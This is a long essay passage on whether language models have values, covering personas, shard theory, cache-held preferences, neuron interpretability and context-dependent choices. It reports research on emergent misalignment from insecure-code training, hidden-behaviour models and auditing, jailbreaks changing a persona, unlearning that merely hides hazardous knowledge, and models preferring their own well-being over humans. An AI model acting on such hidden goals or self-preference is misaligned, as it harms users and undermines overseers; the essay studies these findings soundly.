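Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, make the bolder claim that characters plausibly have beliefs and desires, not just quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. They rely on Daniel Dennett's view that a system has mental states if attributing them allows efficient and accurate predictions that lower-level descriptions do not. Dennett calls such states real patterns. A standard example is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The glider is a shape that travels across the grid, and an observer who tracks it can predict what will happen without calculating the state of every cell.

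Not every useful character passes this test. Keeling and Street imagine a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next move from her desire to keep order at court, but he can predict it equally well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her beliefs about what the Queen is like. This second explanation needs two minds instead of four, and it still works when the players break character to argue about the rules. Keeling and Street conclude that the Queen has no mind of her own.

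The assistant would be like the Queen if someone else's mind explained its behaviour equally well. That mind might be the user's, if the user is imagining a companion, as the castaway Chuck does with a volleyball called Wilson in the film *Cast Away*. Keeling and Street reply that if a second castaway arrived, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson would do next. Two users who disagree about whether an assistant will refuse a request, however, can make the request and see.

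The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting character is an illusion, because data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each process a different step of one conversation. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the conversation rather than in any one copy of the model. If a user criticises the assistant for being condescending, the assistant may be quicker to apologise later, wherever the computation then takes place. This is a good answer, because copies with the same weights and the same history would be disposed to continue in the same way.

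Birch adds that many models are mixtures of experts, which send different inputs through different sub-networks. This matters less than it seems to, because developers normally train the sub-networks together with the mechanism that chooses between them, so they all belong to one set of weights. An unused sub-network is like the small network's ReLU term when that term is 0.

Keeling and Street say that a character the weights could produce, but no conversation has brought out, is only a potential mind. They therefore disagree with dispositionalists, who can say that a model values honesty even when nobody is using it. On Keeling and Street's view, there is not yet any character to value honesty.

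The model that is adding 17 and 25 is a harder case. For Keeling and Street, a character becomes actual when its dispositions appear in a conversation. If this applied to each disposition separately, the assistant wouldn't value honesty until the subject came up, and a sleeping person's values would be in doubt for the same reason. It is more sensible to require only that enough of the character's dispositions have appeared, and to allow that it has others.

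### One character or one agent behind them all

In *The persona selection model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a network that learns to predict human writing learns to simulate many kinds of people and characters. Later training selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, each training example works like evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

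Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Assistant has a 99% chance of being conscientious and a 1% chance of being malicious. A malicious character hides a security flaw in its code half the time, and a conscientious one leaves a flaw once in 200 times. After one flawed program, the two possibilities are about equally likely, since 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 0.005. After a second, the chance of malice is about 99%. Real training shifts the odds in much smaller steps. If the user had asked for flawed code to teach a security class, both characters would have supplied it, so the example would barely have changed the odds.

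In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, but models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a class did not.

If the persona selection model is right, training makes one character likely to appear in nearly every conversation, rather than producing a new honest agent for each. A persona's values can therefore extend far beyond any single conversation.

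A rival idea is that one agent lies behind all the personas and presents whichever suits its purposes. People usually call this agent the shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. If there were such an agent, the assistant would be a role it plays, as the Queen is a role Roberta plays, and only the agent's values would count.

The first of Keeling and Street's two reasons for rejecting this idea is that many copies of a model, or several different models, may contribute to one character, so there is no single mind to play it. This argument is weak when the copies are identical. They think a character survives being passed between such copies, and an agent behind the character could presumably survive it too.

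Their second and better reason rests on evidence from Marks and colleagues that outside the chat format, a trained assistant model behaves much like a model that has only learned to predict text. It may produce strings of JSON, a data format, that make no psychological sense. An agent with purposes of its own should keep them when the text isn't a chat. But strange output doesn't rule out such an agent, because its purposes might not show in those texts. The transfer of Gemma's preference vector between personas doesn't settle the question either, since personas can share mechanisms without sharing a goal.

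The Dungeons and Dragons example also applies to personas that a user requests. Suppose an assistant playing a villain drops the role to answer a question about tax. An observer could have predicted this by thinking of it as an assistant playing a villain, but not by thinking only of the villain. By Keeling and Street's standard, the values here belong to the assistant rather than the villain. However, they suggest that if a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training, changes the character suddenly and radically, a new character may have replaced the old one.

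### Values that contexts activate

Shard theory can explain why a model's values seem to change with context, without treating each context as a new agent. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set it out in a series of online posts in 2022, including *The shard theory of human values*. In their account, a shard of value consists of computations that similar past rewards have strengthened and that certain contexts activate.

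Their example is a baby who grabs a pouch of juice and likes the taste. The reward strengthens whatever computations led to the grabbing, so the baby is more likely to reach for juice the next time she sees it. As the child learns more, the same shard can influence longer plans, such as going to the kitchen, but it has little influence when nothing brings juice to mind. The child ends up wanting juice and not simply reward.

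In the small network, one could call the 2h in each option's score an honesty shard. The term −3·ReLU(h + c − 1), which has an effect only after a request for flattery, would be a flattery shard.

A shard has a standing element, the computation that training has stored in the weights, and an occurrent element, that computation running when a context activates it. A persona could be a group of shards that a prompt tends to activate together. The network would then have the values, and the persona would be a description of which ones were active.

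Some later evidence fits the theory. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Turner and colleagues studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes where it was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. They found eleven channels (groups of activations) that tracked the cheese, and could partly control where the network went by changing them.

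Shard theory's main weakness is that its definition covers too much. A computation that puts a comma before "but" also results from training and runs only in certain contexts, yet nobody would call it a value. The theory needs a further standard for deciding which computations evaluate anything, such as the three tests Gilg and colleagues proposed.

### A preference hidden in the cache

Shards are stored in the weights, but Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, looked for a preference that exists only in the key-value cache. They first computed a valence vector for each of seven open-weight models. To do this, they took the average difference between the model's activations on passages about pleasant states, such as relief, and unpleasant ones, such as dread, then removed the main directions in which its activations on neutral passages vary.

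In each session, the model visited two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone W6 and Zone H0, six times each. On every visit it wrote a few sentences about its experience there. In the first version of the experiment, the researchers steered the model with the valence vector during visits to one zone, then switched the steering off and asked it which zone it would continue in. Positive steering made the model write more pleasant descriptions of that zone and choose it more readily.

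The model could have been responding to its own descriptions, so the researchers rebuilt the cache from the same text without steering. The text alone influenced the choice, but the original cache had an additional effect.

The second version isolates this hidden effect. The model wrote all twelve descriptions without steering. The researchers then ran the same text through it again and applied the vector only during the turns about one zone. Steering was off when the model chose. They measured its preference as

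m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

and compared m with its value for the same text and no steering at all.

In one session with the model OLMo-2-32B, which may not be typical, the full positive dose of steering raised m from 1.78 to 3.53. If those two answers were the only possible ones, the probability of choosing the steered zone would rise from about 86% to 97%. The model would probably have chosen that zone anyway, but an increase of 1.75 multiplies the odds by almost six, which would raise a 50% probability to about 85%. Over 160 sessions with OLMo, the preference for the steered zone rose steadily as the steering went from negative to positive.

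Berg and Kaiser found robust hidden effects in five of the seven models, all except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. In those five, vectors for contrasts such as indoors and outdoors had smaller effects than the valence vector. The effect also changed sign when the models were asked which zone to avoid, so steering had not just made them more likely to repeat one zone's name. Most models could still reproduce the passages accurately, which suggests that steering had not simply garbled their record of the text.

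The weights and the visible text were the same with and without steering, so the difference must have been in the cache. Whether a state counts as standing depends on what it has to outlast. The cached state is standing relative to the conversation, because it forms while the model processes a turn about W6, persists through turns about H0, and can affect the choice several turns later. But it consists of activations that disappear with the conversation, so it is occurrent relative to the weights.

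The result also complicates the idea of a thread. Chalmers links instances by their conversation history, and Keeling and Street say that the context and the model's dispositions fully constitute a character's psychology. Yet Berg and Kaiser produced different preferences from the same text and weights. Either the history must include the cache, or two threads with identical histories can have different preferences. This problem doesn't arise in ordinary use, because the weights and text determine the cache. But if a provider switches to a different model, the new model has to compute its own cache from the text, and anything held only in the old cache is lost.

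Whether the cached preference belongs to the assistant character is less clear. In a further experiment, the researchers attributed the visits to someone called Maya and then asked the model to choose for itself. In the three models tested, steering during Maya's visits changed the model's choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering during its own visits. The cache therefore seems to record something like "this zone is good" more than "I liked it here". When both visitors appeared in one conversation, Maya's visits had somewhat less effect than the model's own (0.88 and 0.80 times as much in the two models tested).

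A preference between meaningless zones is also much less than a value, because the model has no apparent reasons for it and may not endorse it. The experiment shows only that the cache can hold an evaluative state that persists and affects a later choice, as a value belonging to a conversation would have to.

The weights still determine whether the model acts on such a state. The effect was nearly absent in the original OLMo model and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a training stage that makes preferred responses more probable than rejected ones. The valence vector hardly changed between stages, so training seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices.

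### Shared weights and separate values

Suppose a model refuses to write fake reviews in 10,000 separate conversations. If each conversation has its own values, then there are 10,000 separate values that happen to match. Critics say that the weights explain the match, so there is only one value, and it belongs to the model. Defenders reply that values with the same origin can still be distinct. Identical twins with the same upbringing may both love chess, but each has her own love of it, and one could lose hers while the other kept hers.

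The comparison with twins only partly helps the defenders, because the twins' upbringing is over, whereas the weights help produce every token of a conversation. If a developer edited the weights halfway through, the assistant might agree to write a fake review in its next reply, even though the earlier conversation was unchanged. The weights are therefore part of what makes the assistant value honesty now, not just the origin of that value. Keeling and Street accept something close to this, since they think a character survives a change of model only if the new model can carry on its dispositions.

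One way to decide whether a value belongs to the model, the persona or the conversation is to check whether it would appear in a fresh conversation. Without the history of steering, the preference for Zone W6 has no basis, so it makes sense to attribute it to the conversation. But if a model refuses to write fake reviews in its first reply in almost every conversation, no particular history explains the refusal, so it is simpler to attribute that value to the model, or to the assistant persona that training has made its default.

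Prompted personas fall in between. The preferences of Gemma's evil persona depend on a few sentences of instructions, but can reappear in any conversation that includes those instructions. Congdon thinks few of a model's preferences persist across contexts, and gives the Claude models' support for animal welfare as one that does. If so, the weights may allow a model to take on many different values when prompted, but give it rather few that it has whatever the prompt.

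## Whether a standing value is a distinct part of the weights

If a model has a value regardless of the prompt, that value presumably depends on the model's weights. A separate question is whether some part of the weights is responsible for that value and little else. If so, a developer could remove the model's honesty, for example, without affecting its kindness or its ability to speak French. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) raised the equivalent question about beliefs in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argued that beliefs, as commonly understood, are separable in this way, but that some neural networks contain nothing that is.

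"Folk psychology" is philosophers' name for the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Connectionism is the attempt to model the mind with neural networks, and eliminativism is the view that beliefs and desires do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues argued in the 1990 paper that if networks of a certain kind give the right account of human memory, then eliminativism is true. They took no position on whether those networks do give the right account. They wrote mainly about beliefs but thought the argument extended easily to desires and the other attitudes.

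### Beliefs as separable causes

According to Ramsey and colleagues, folk psychology treats an attitude as a state that is about something in particular, helps to cause behaviour and other attitudes, and is "functionally discrete". They call these claims together propositional modularity. Attitudes are discrete partly in that people can gain or lose one belief at a time. Henry, for example, wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. An attitude can also have an effect on one occasion and not on another. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would be enough to take her to the office. On the common-sense view, she may still have gone there today only because she wanted to talk to her assistant.

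Many older models of memory store each item as a distinct part. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, and a programmer can delete one node without changing the others.

Ramsey and colleagues had in mind networks that store information across many weights and whose internal units do not stand for anything recognisable. The networks must also be meant as theories of how people think, since a network that was merely the hardware for a more traditional program would give no reason to doubt that people have beliefs.

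To illustrate, they trained a small network, Network A, to classify 16 sentences as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If each unit was connected to every unit in the next layer, the network had 68 weights and five biases (constants that the units add to their sums). They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two sentences that weren't in the training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

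In Network A, many of the weights and hidden units contribute to each answer, and each contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of the network represents the proposition that dogs have fur, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of that proposition helped cause a given output.

They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra sentence. One could train any number of such networks that classify "Dogs have fur" as true but have nothing else in common that a connectionist could describe. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine kind, with laws to be discovered about them, whereas on the connectionist theory they would be a miscellaneous collection.

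The differences between the weights of networks A and B may have had little to do with fish eggs. Training usually starts from random weights, and two networks that start with different weights will end up with different weights even if they learn the same sentences. Developers now usually train a copy of an existing model further, so they can compare the weights before and after to see what the new training changed.

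### Activation patterns and dispositions

Several people, including Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, suggested that the beliefs were in the hidden units' activations. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), and each sentence has its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that such patterns are too brief to be beliefs. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, probably without thinking about it until now, but an activation pattern exists only while the network processes the sentence. The network also has only one pattern at a time, while people have many beliefs at once.

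Ned Block and Frank Jackson suggested something closer to the mapping that Chalmers later proposed. They took a long-standing belief to be a disposition, which a network can have at any time, to produce an activation pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that these dispositions last but denied that they are discrete causes. In their example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying, and common sense allows that he used only one. A network may be disposed to respond in one way to a sentence about the hotel and in another to a sentence about the train. But Ramsey and colleagues saw no way to say that only one of these dispositions played a part in its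 response to a sentence about the butler.

This is a good objection for Network A, which has four hidden units and handles one sentence at a time. It is much weaker against a language model, which computes a long vector for every token at every layer, so many representations can be active while many others are inactive. Suppose a model infers that the butler is lying. A researcher could suppress whatever in its activations represents the hotel being closed, then do the same for the train, and see which change disrupts the inference. Standing beliefs could then be dispositions to produce active states, and the active states could be the separable causes. Ramsey and colleagues rejected activation patterns for being brief and dispositions for being inseparable, but neither objection counts against a view in which the dispositions persist and the activation patterns cause the inference.

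*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism. Much of the debate has focused on its premise about common sense. Some critics deny that folk psychology includes any claims about how the mind is built. People explained one another's actions by beliefs long before anyone knew what the brain does, and it would be odd if a discovery about storage could show they were wrong every time. Alice's case is the best answer to these critics, since it does seem natural to ask which desire made her go to the office.

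William Lycan, whom Ramsey and colleagues quote in a note, thinks "belief" may turn out to refer to an inner state with only a few of the properties that common sense ascribes to it. They object that, by this standard, phlogiston exists and is oxygen. But they also point out that astronomers still believed in the planets after Copernicus, even though Ptolemy had been badly wrong about them, and they admit that nobody has a general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart. If beliefs turned out not to be discrete, it would be a matter of judgement whether to say that they don't exist or that they are unlike what people had supposed.

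The most important reply for present-day models is that a network might store propositions separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, but someone who knew the system could still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding this kind of storage in networks like theirs would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to show that it was likely.

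### Removing a value from a small network

Alice's case already concerns desires, so the argument carries over to values with little change. Suppose a model tells a forager that a mushroom is a death cap. The model values both honesty and the forager's safety, and either value would have been enough to produce the warning. If the two values are discrete, there is a fact about which one produced it, and a developer could remove one and keep the other. If the same weights are responsible for both, it isn't obvious that either is true.

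The small network that judged a bad poem shows what is at stake. In an ordinary conversation its score for an option is

u = 2h + p

where h is honesty and p is how pleasing the option is. The value of honesty is in one place, the weight of 2, and setting that weight to 0 removes it without affecting p. But suppose that the network's two hidden units compute a = h + p and b = h − p instead. The network will give every option the same score as before if

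u = 1.5a + 0.5b

and now neither weight belongs to honesty. Setting the 1.5 to 0 leaves 0.5h − 0.5p, so the network favours honesty less than before and also counts it against an option that the user will like it. When the user asks about bold and italics, h is 0, yet both units are still active.

The value of honesty is still separable here, although this looks like a small version of Network A. If a developer lowers both weights by 1, the score becomes 0.5a − 0.5b, which equals p. This removes the preference for honesty and changes nothing else. Like the sentence in the word processor, the value is discrete even though it is spread across more than one place.

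The pair (1, 1) is a difference between two sets of weights. If the developer had started with 0.5a − 0.5b and trained the network until it reached 1.5a + 0.5b, subtracting the old weights from the new ones would give this pair. Subtracting the pair from the trained weights would undo the training, and adding it to them would give 2.5a + 1.5b, or 4h + p, which doubles the weight on honesty. The same subtraction is possible in a model with billions of weights. If values were discrete, one would hope to find a difference for each value that could be added or removed without affecting the others.

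Such a difference may have a different effect in another context, however, because networks are not linear throughout. After a request for flattery, the small network also subtracts 3 from the score of frank criticism, so the developer's change lowers that score from −1 to −3. Removing "the value of honesty" left an aversion to honesty that appears only when someone asks for flattery. In the terms of shard theory, the change removed one shard but not another. If a large model's honesty also consists of many computations that run in different contexts, a single change to the weights may not remove all of it.

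### Training a model to prefer one word

A simple way to test whether a value is discrete is to train a model to have one new preference and look for other effects. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They use "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning the reward that a system can expect from its current position. The axis they looked for would show whether the model represents itself as likely to succeed, rather than whether it represents something as good.

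To find the axis, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a secret rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. For paragraphs written just after the player had worked out the rule, they subtracted Qwen's average activations before the required feature, such as the dash, from its average activations after it. Steering Qwen towards the high end of the axis made it less likely to stop and correct itself on mathematics problems, and steering it towards the low end made it more likely to do so.

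Jiang and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. Before this training, the chosen word scored highest on the axis among the listed words in 21% of trials, which is close to chance; afterwards, it did so in 36.2%. The chosen word's score also rose when it appeared in an ordinary sentence, by about 25 times as much as the scores of control words, so in that respect the effect of the training was largely specific to the chosen word.

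When 20 of these models were asked to use the preferred word in function and variable names while solving 225 programming problems, they also wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as Qwen had done when steered towards the high end of the axis. Control words had no such effect, and using a word that a model had been trained to avoid had the opposite effect.

In folk psychology, a change in one attitude can change another. Someone who learns that the keys are in the refrigerator will often stop believing that they are in a jacket pocket, because both beliefs are about where the keys are. But a fondness for the word "grapefruit" is no reason to explain one's code less. It seems more likely that the preference and the model's confidence share some mechanisms, and Ramsey and colleagues thought that kind of overlap was incompatible with separate attitudes.

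The axis probably isn't the preference itself, though. Even after training, the preferred word did not score highest in almost two thirds of trials. Its score did not rise in the same way when it appeared in the user's list, and steering an option towards high value on the axis did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues therefore interpret the axis as confidence in what the assistant is doing, not the desirability of the word. They measured activations and did not look for the weights responsible, so their results would also fit a discrete preference elsewhere in the model that affects confidence.

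Spillover can be much more serious than missing comments. For example, models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave malicious answers. If a concern for secure code were stored separately from goodwill towards users, training against that concern should have left the goodwill unchanged. If the persona selection model is right, and such training changes which character appears, a model's values may be hard to separate for the same reason that a novelist can't easily make a hero cruel in one chapter without changing what readers expect of him in the next.

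### What single neurons contribute

Each layer of a transformer contains a small network, called an MLP, that refines the result of self-attention. The MLP's hidden units are usually called neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the model's running computation. The fixed vector is part of the weights. If each neuron had one understandable function, the weights would already be divided into meaningful parts, and the burden of proof that Ramsey and colleagues placed on their critics would be easier to meet.

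Until recently, most researchers thought that neurons had no such functions. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to break activations down into more intelligible features.

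Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". It estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began with one thing and grew outwards from it. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

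The 90% figure depends on what counts as "one thing", as Cammarata acknowledges. Better tools partly explain the change in outlook. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose.

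Other work supports the more modest claim that neurons are reasonable units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that accounting for what a model does takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that in one model with many specialised sub-networks, switching off all but the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the sub-networks selected for each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

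In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% increase. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token. Unlike Network A, where all the hidden units could matter to every answer, these large models leave most of their neurons idle or nearly idle at any given token. This is what one would expect if much of what a model has stored is inactive, although a single prediction still uses a great many neurons.

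### Neurons, facts and values

A neuron with a single function may still support many beliefs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's computation as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's function is intelligible, but removing it might weaken the model's grasp of two unrelated facts.

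Shone and Dunlap also report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. They describe facts as distributed but still readable, which falls between the two possibilities Ramsey and colleagues considered. The parts are interpretable, as folk psychology requires, but each is only part of a fact and belongs to several facts at once.

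The difference between concepts and whole attitudes is even greater for values. Chalmers points out that the concepts of killing and of humans could both be active in a system whether it represented "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition would not settle whether the system wanted it to be true, believed it or was only supposing it. A neuron that represented only honesty might be active when the model refuses to lie, plans a lie or summarises an essay by Kant. Finding that neuron would show where the model represents honesty, but the model's valuing of honesty would consist in how the neuron connects to others and to the output.

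Nanda worries mainly about combinations of this kind. In the Hindustan Times's fanciful example, a neuron that responds to pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Even an accurate and complete catalogue of neurons and their functions could leave out the model's aims.

The assistant's character does not seem to depend on any one neuron either. The *Neuron Persona Library* records a model's replies to "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down, one at a time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Pushing any one of thousands of different neurons far enough can therefore displace the assistant. However, a strong push may take the network well outside its normal operation, and the experiment changed activations, not weights.

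Comparing a model before and after further training gives more direct evidence about weights. Shone and Dunlap did this neuron by neuron for models with hidden behaviours, including models made malicious by narrow training of the kind Betley and colleagues used. They found that the training reused functions that neurons already had, and that the changed neurons helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviour. This reuse suggests that a new tendency is mostly a new use of existing parts, which the model still uses for other things.

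Removal seems harder than detection. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, much as packing protects the wine glass without making it less fragile. Henry can lose only his belief about the car keys, but developers can't yet reliably remove a single belief from a model without affecting others. The edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome came closer, though its effects were inconsistent. Values are likely to be harder to isolate, because honesty matters in far more conversations than a fact about the tower does.

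These results only partly meet the demand of 1990. Language models contain interpretable parts, some of which are active while others are idle, so the claim that nothing in such a network could correspond to folk psychology is too strong. But nobody has isolated a part of the weights responsible for a model's honesty and little else. The overlap between facts, and between a preference and confidence, makes it doubtful that one exists.

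### Whether a dispositionalist needs discrete values

This should trouble anyone who thinks that a standing value is a stored item, such as a sentence in memory. A dispositionalist, who identifies the value with a pattern of responses, has much less reason to be troubled, because two dispositions can share a basis and both be real. The molecular structure of a wine glass, for example, makes it both fragile and a poor conductor of electricity.

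Glasses, icicles and dry biscuits have little in common at the molecular level, but "fragile" is a useful word for them because they would all break if dropped. "Honest" can be useful in the same way for two models with different weights. This also answers the complaint about genuine kinds from Ramsey and colleagues, who thought that networks which had learned the same thing would have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe.

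Alice's case is harder. Suppose the model would warn the forager 99% of the time with both honesty and a concern for safety, 95% of the time with either one alone, and 10% of the time with neither. Removing just one value hardly changes the probability of a warning. These results would show that either value is enough to make a warning likely, but not which one was active when the model gave this warning.

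A dispositionalist could deny that there is always a fact about which explanation is correct. Ryle might have said that the warning fits both patterns, so both explanations are correct. That seems acceptable for the forager, who gets the same good advice either way. It is less satisfying when one motive is good and the other is bad. For instance, a model that reports its own mistake might do so from honesty or because it expects to be caught.

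Two dispositions can depend on the same weights, and one can still show itself without the other. If Stout is right that an active value is a disposition that is currently showing itself, a dispositionalist can say that a network's honesty was active while its concern for safety was dormant, as long as the network's activations differ depending on which value is active. This doesn't require each value to have a separate place in the weights.

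It does require the activations to distinguish one value from another, and so far there is little evidence that they do. The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma and the axis shared by Che and Wu's ten values both look like broad leanings. If those were the only evaluative states a model had, they could show that it favoured warning the forager, but not whether it did so for the sake of honesty or safety.

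## Whether a model's choices are stable enough to count as one set of values

A dispositionalist does not need each value to have its own part of the weights, but does need the model's choices to follow a pattern. Suppose a model favours honesty over popularity when it writes an essay, but popularity over honesty when it writes a blog post. It might have no settled preference between the two, or it might have a settled preference that depends on the kind of writing. Since 2025, several groups have looked for such shifts by offering models the same choices under different conditions.

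### Choices that seemed to reveal one scale

Early attempts to measure models' values used questionnaires written for people, and the answers often changed with the order of the questions or the format of the reply. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues instead asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of about 500 outcomes. The researchers used Thurstone's formula to fit a utility to each outcome and treated any remaining inconsistency as random variation.

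*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the fitted utilities were highly coherent, more so in larger models, and that models from different developers tended to agree. The results held up when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, reworded them, relabelled the options or put unrelated text before the questions. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models. They also used the utilities to calculate exchange rates, such as how many American lives a model would trade for one Japanese life. Some results were alarming, including a preference for the model's own well-being over that of humans.

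These checks changed the wording of a question but not the task. People usually ask a deployed model to write something, and its preferences may show in what it writes. They rarely ask it which of two states of the world it prefers.

### The same choices in different tasks

Trhlik and colleagues kept the choices the same and changed the task. In four conditions, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and had to pick one of two options to complete the piece. In a fifth, "neutral" condition, it saw only the question. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before it answered. Five models, ranging from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made over 1.2 million choices in all.

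One part of the study repeated the work of Mazeika and colleagues with 50 outcomes, such as averting a death in one of seven regions, owing $10,000 or saving 100 elephants. The broad ranking held. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.96 between contexts. That still leaves room for a good deal of movement. If there are n outcomes and d is the number of places each one moves, the correlation is

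ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

With 50 outcomes, the denominator in Spearman's formula is 124,950. If every outcome moved four places in the ranking, Σd² would be 800 and the correlation would still be 0.96. A high correlation is also easy to get from a list that runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, because almost any set of values would rank those two far apart.

Individual outcomes looked less stable. On average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Outcomes about animals moved by an average of 3.1 places and those about human lives by 2.9, while world events moved by only 1.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most worrying example. It ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions in a school essay, for two in a vlog, and for none under the other three conditions.

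The exchange rates between outcomes also varied with context. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues calculated the ratio of the two utilities in each of five contexts, then compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest. Between any two contexts, the ratio typically changed by a factor of 1.55.

These ratios are weaker evidence than the changes in rank, because choices determine only the differences between utilities, while a ratio also depends on where zero is set. Trhlik and colleagues gave "no change" a utility of 0 in every context. Suppose A has a utility of 1 and B has 0.5, so A is worth twice as much as B. If another context makes "no change" more attractive by 0.25 and affects nothing else, the utilities of A and B fall to 0.75 and 0.25. A is then worth three times as much as B, even though the model would choose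 between them exactly as before.

The other part of the study concerned countries. Kerche and colleagues had earlier given GPT-4o-mini 20.3 million comparisons between places and concluded that it systematically favoured the Global North (broadly, the richer countries). Trhlik and colleagues asked six questions about 15 countries. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, and the other two were which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy.

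Llama-3.3-70B's choices differed significantly between contexts in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), each of which covered one pair of contexts on one question. Rewording the prompts produced significant differences in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), and changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of token selection, did so in 8 of 150 (5%). About 5% of comparisons would pass the significance threshold by chance alone, so temperature had no clear effect.

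Some of the effect of context has little to do with values. Across all five models, 31% of the comparisons on the two questions that were more factual were significant, not far below the 40% for matters of taste. A model that ranks countries by life expectancy differently in a vlog than in a news article hasn't changed what it values. But the shifts were larger on matters of taste, where the gap between the average ranks of the Global North and the Global South moved by 1.9 places, compared with 0.4 on the factual questions.

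The bare question was not a neutral baseline. All five models leaned further towards the Global North than their average across contexts when asked the bare question, and further towards the Global South than that average in a vlog. In the test of utilities, the bare question diverged from the other contexts more than any context except the Reddit post. Models also reasoned about it in a formal, heavily hedged style, rather like a school essay. Studies that use only the bare question therefore measure a model's choices in a single context, which is uncommon in everyday use.

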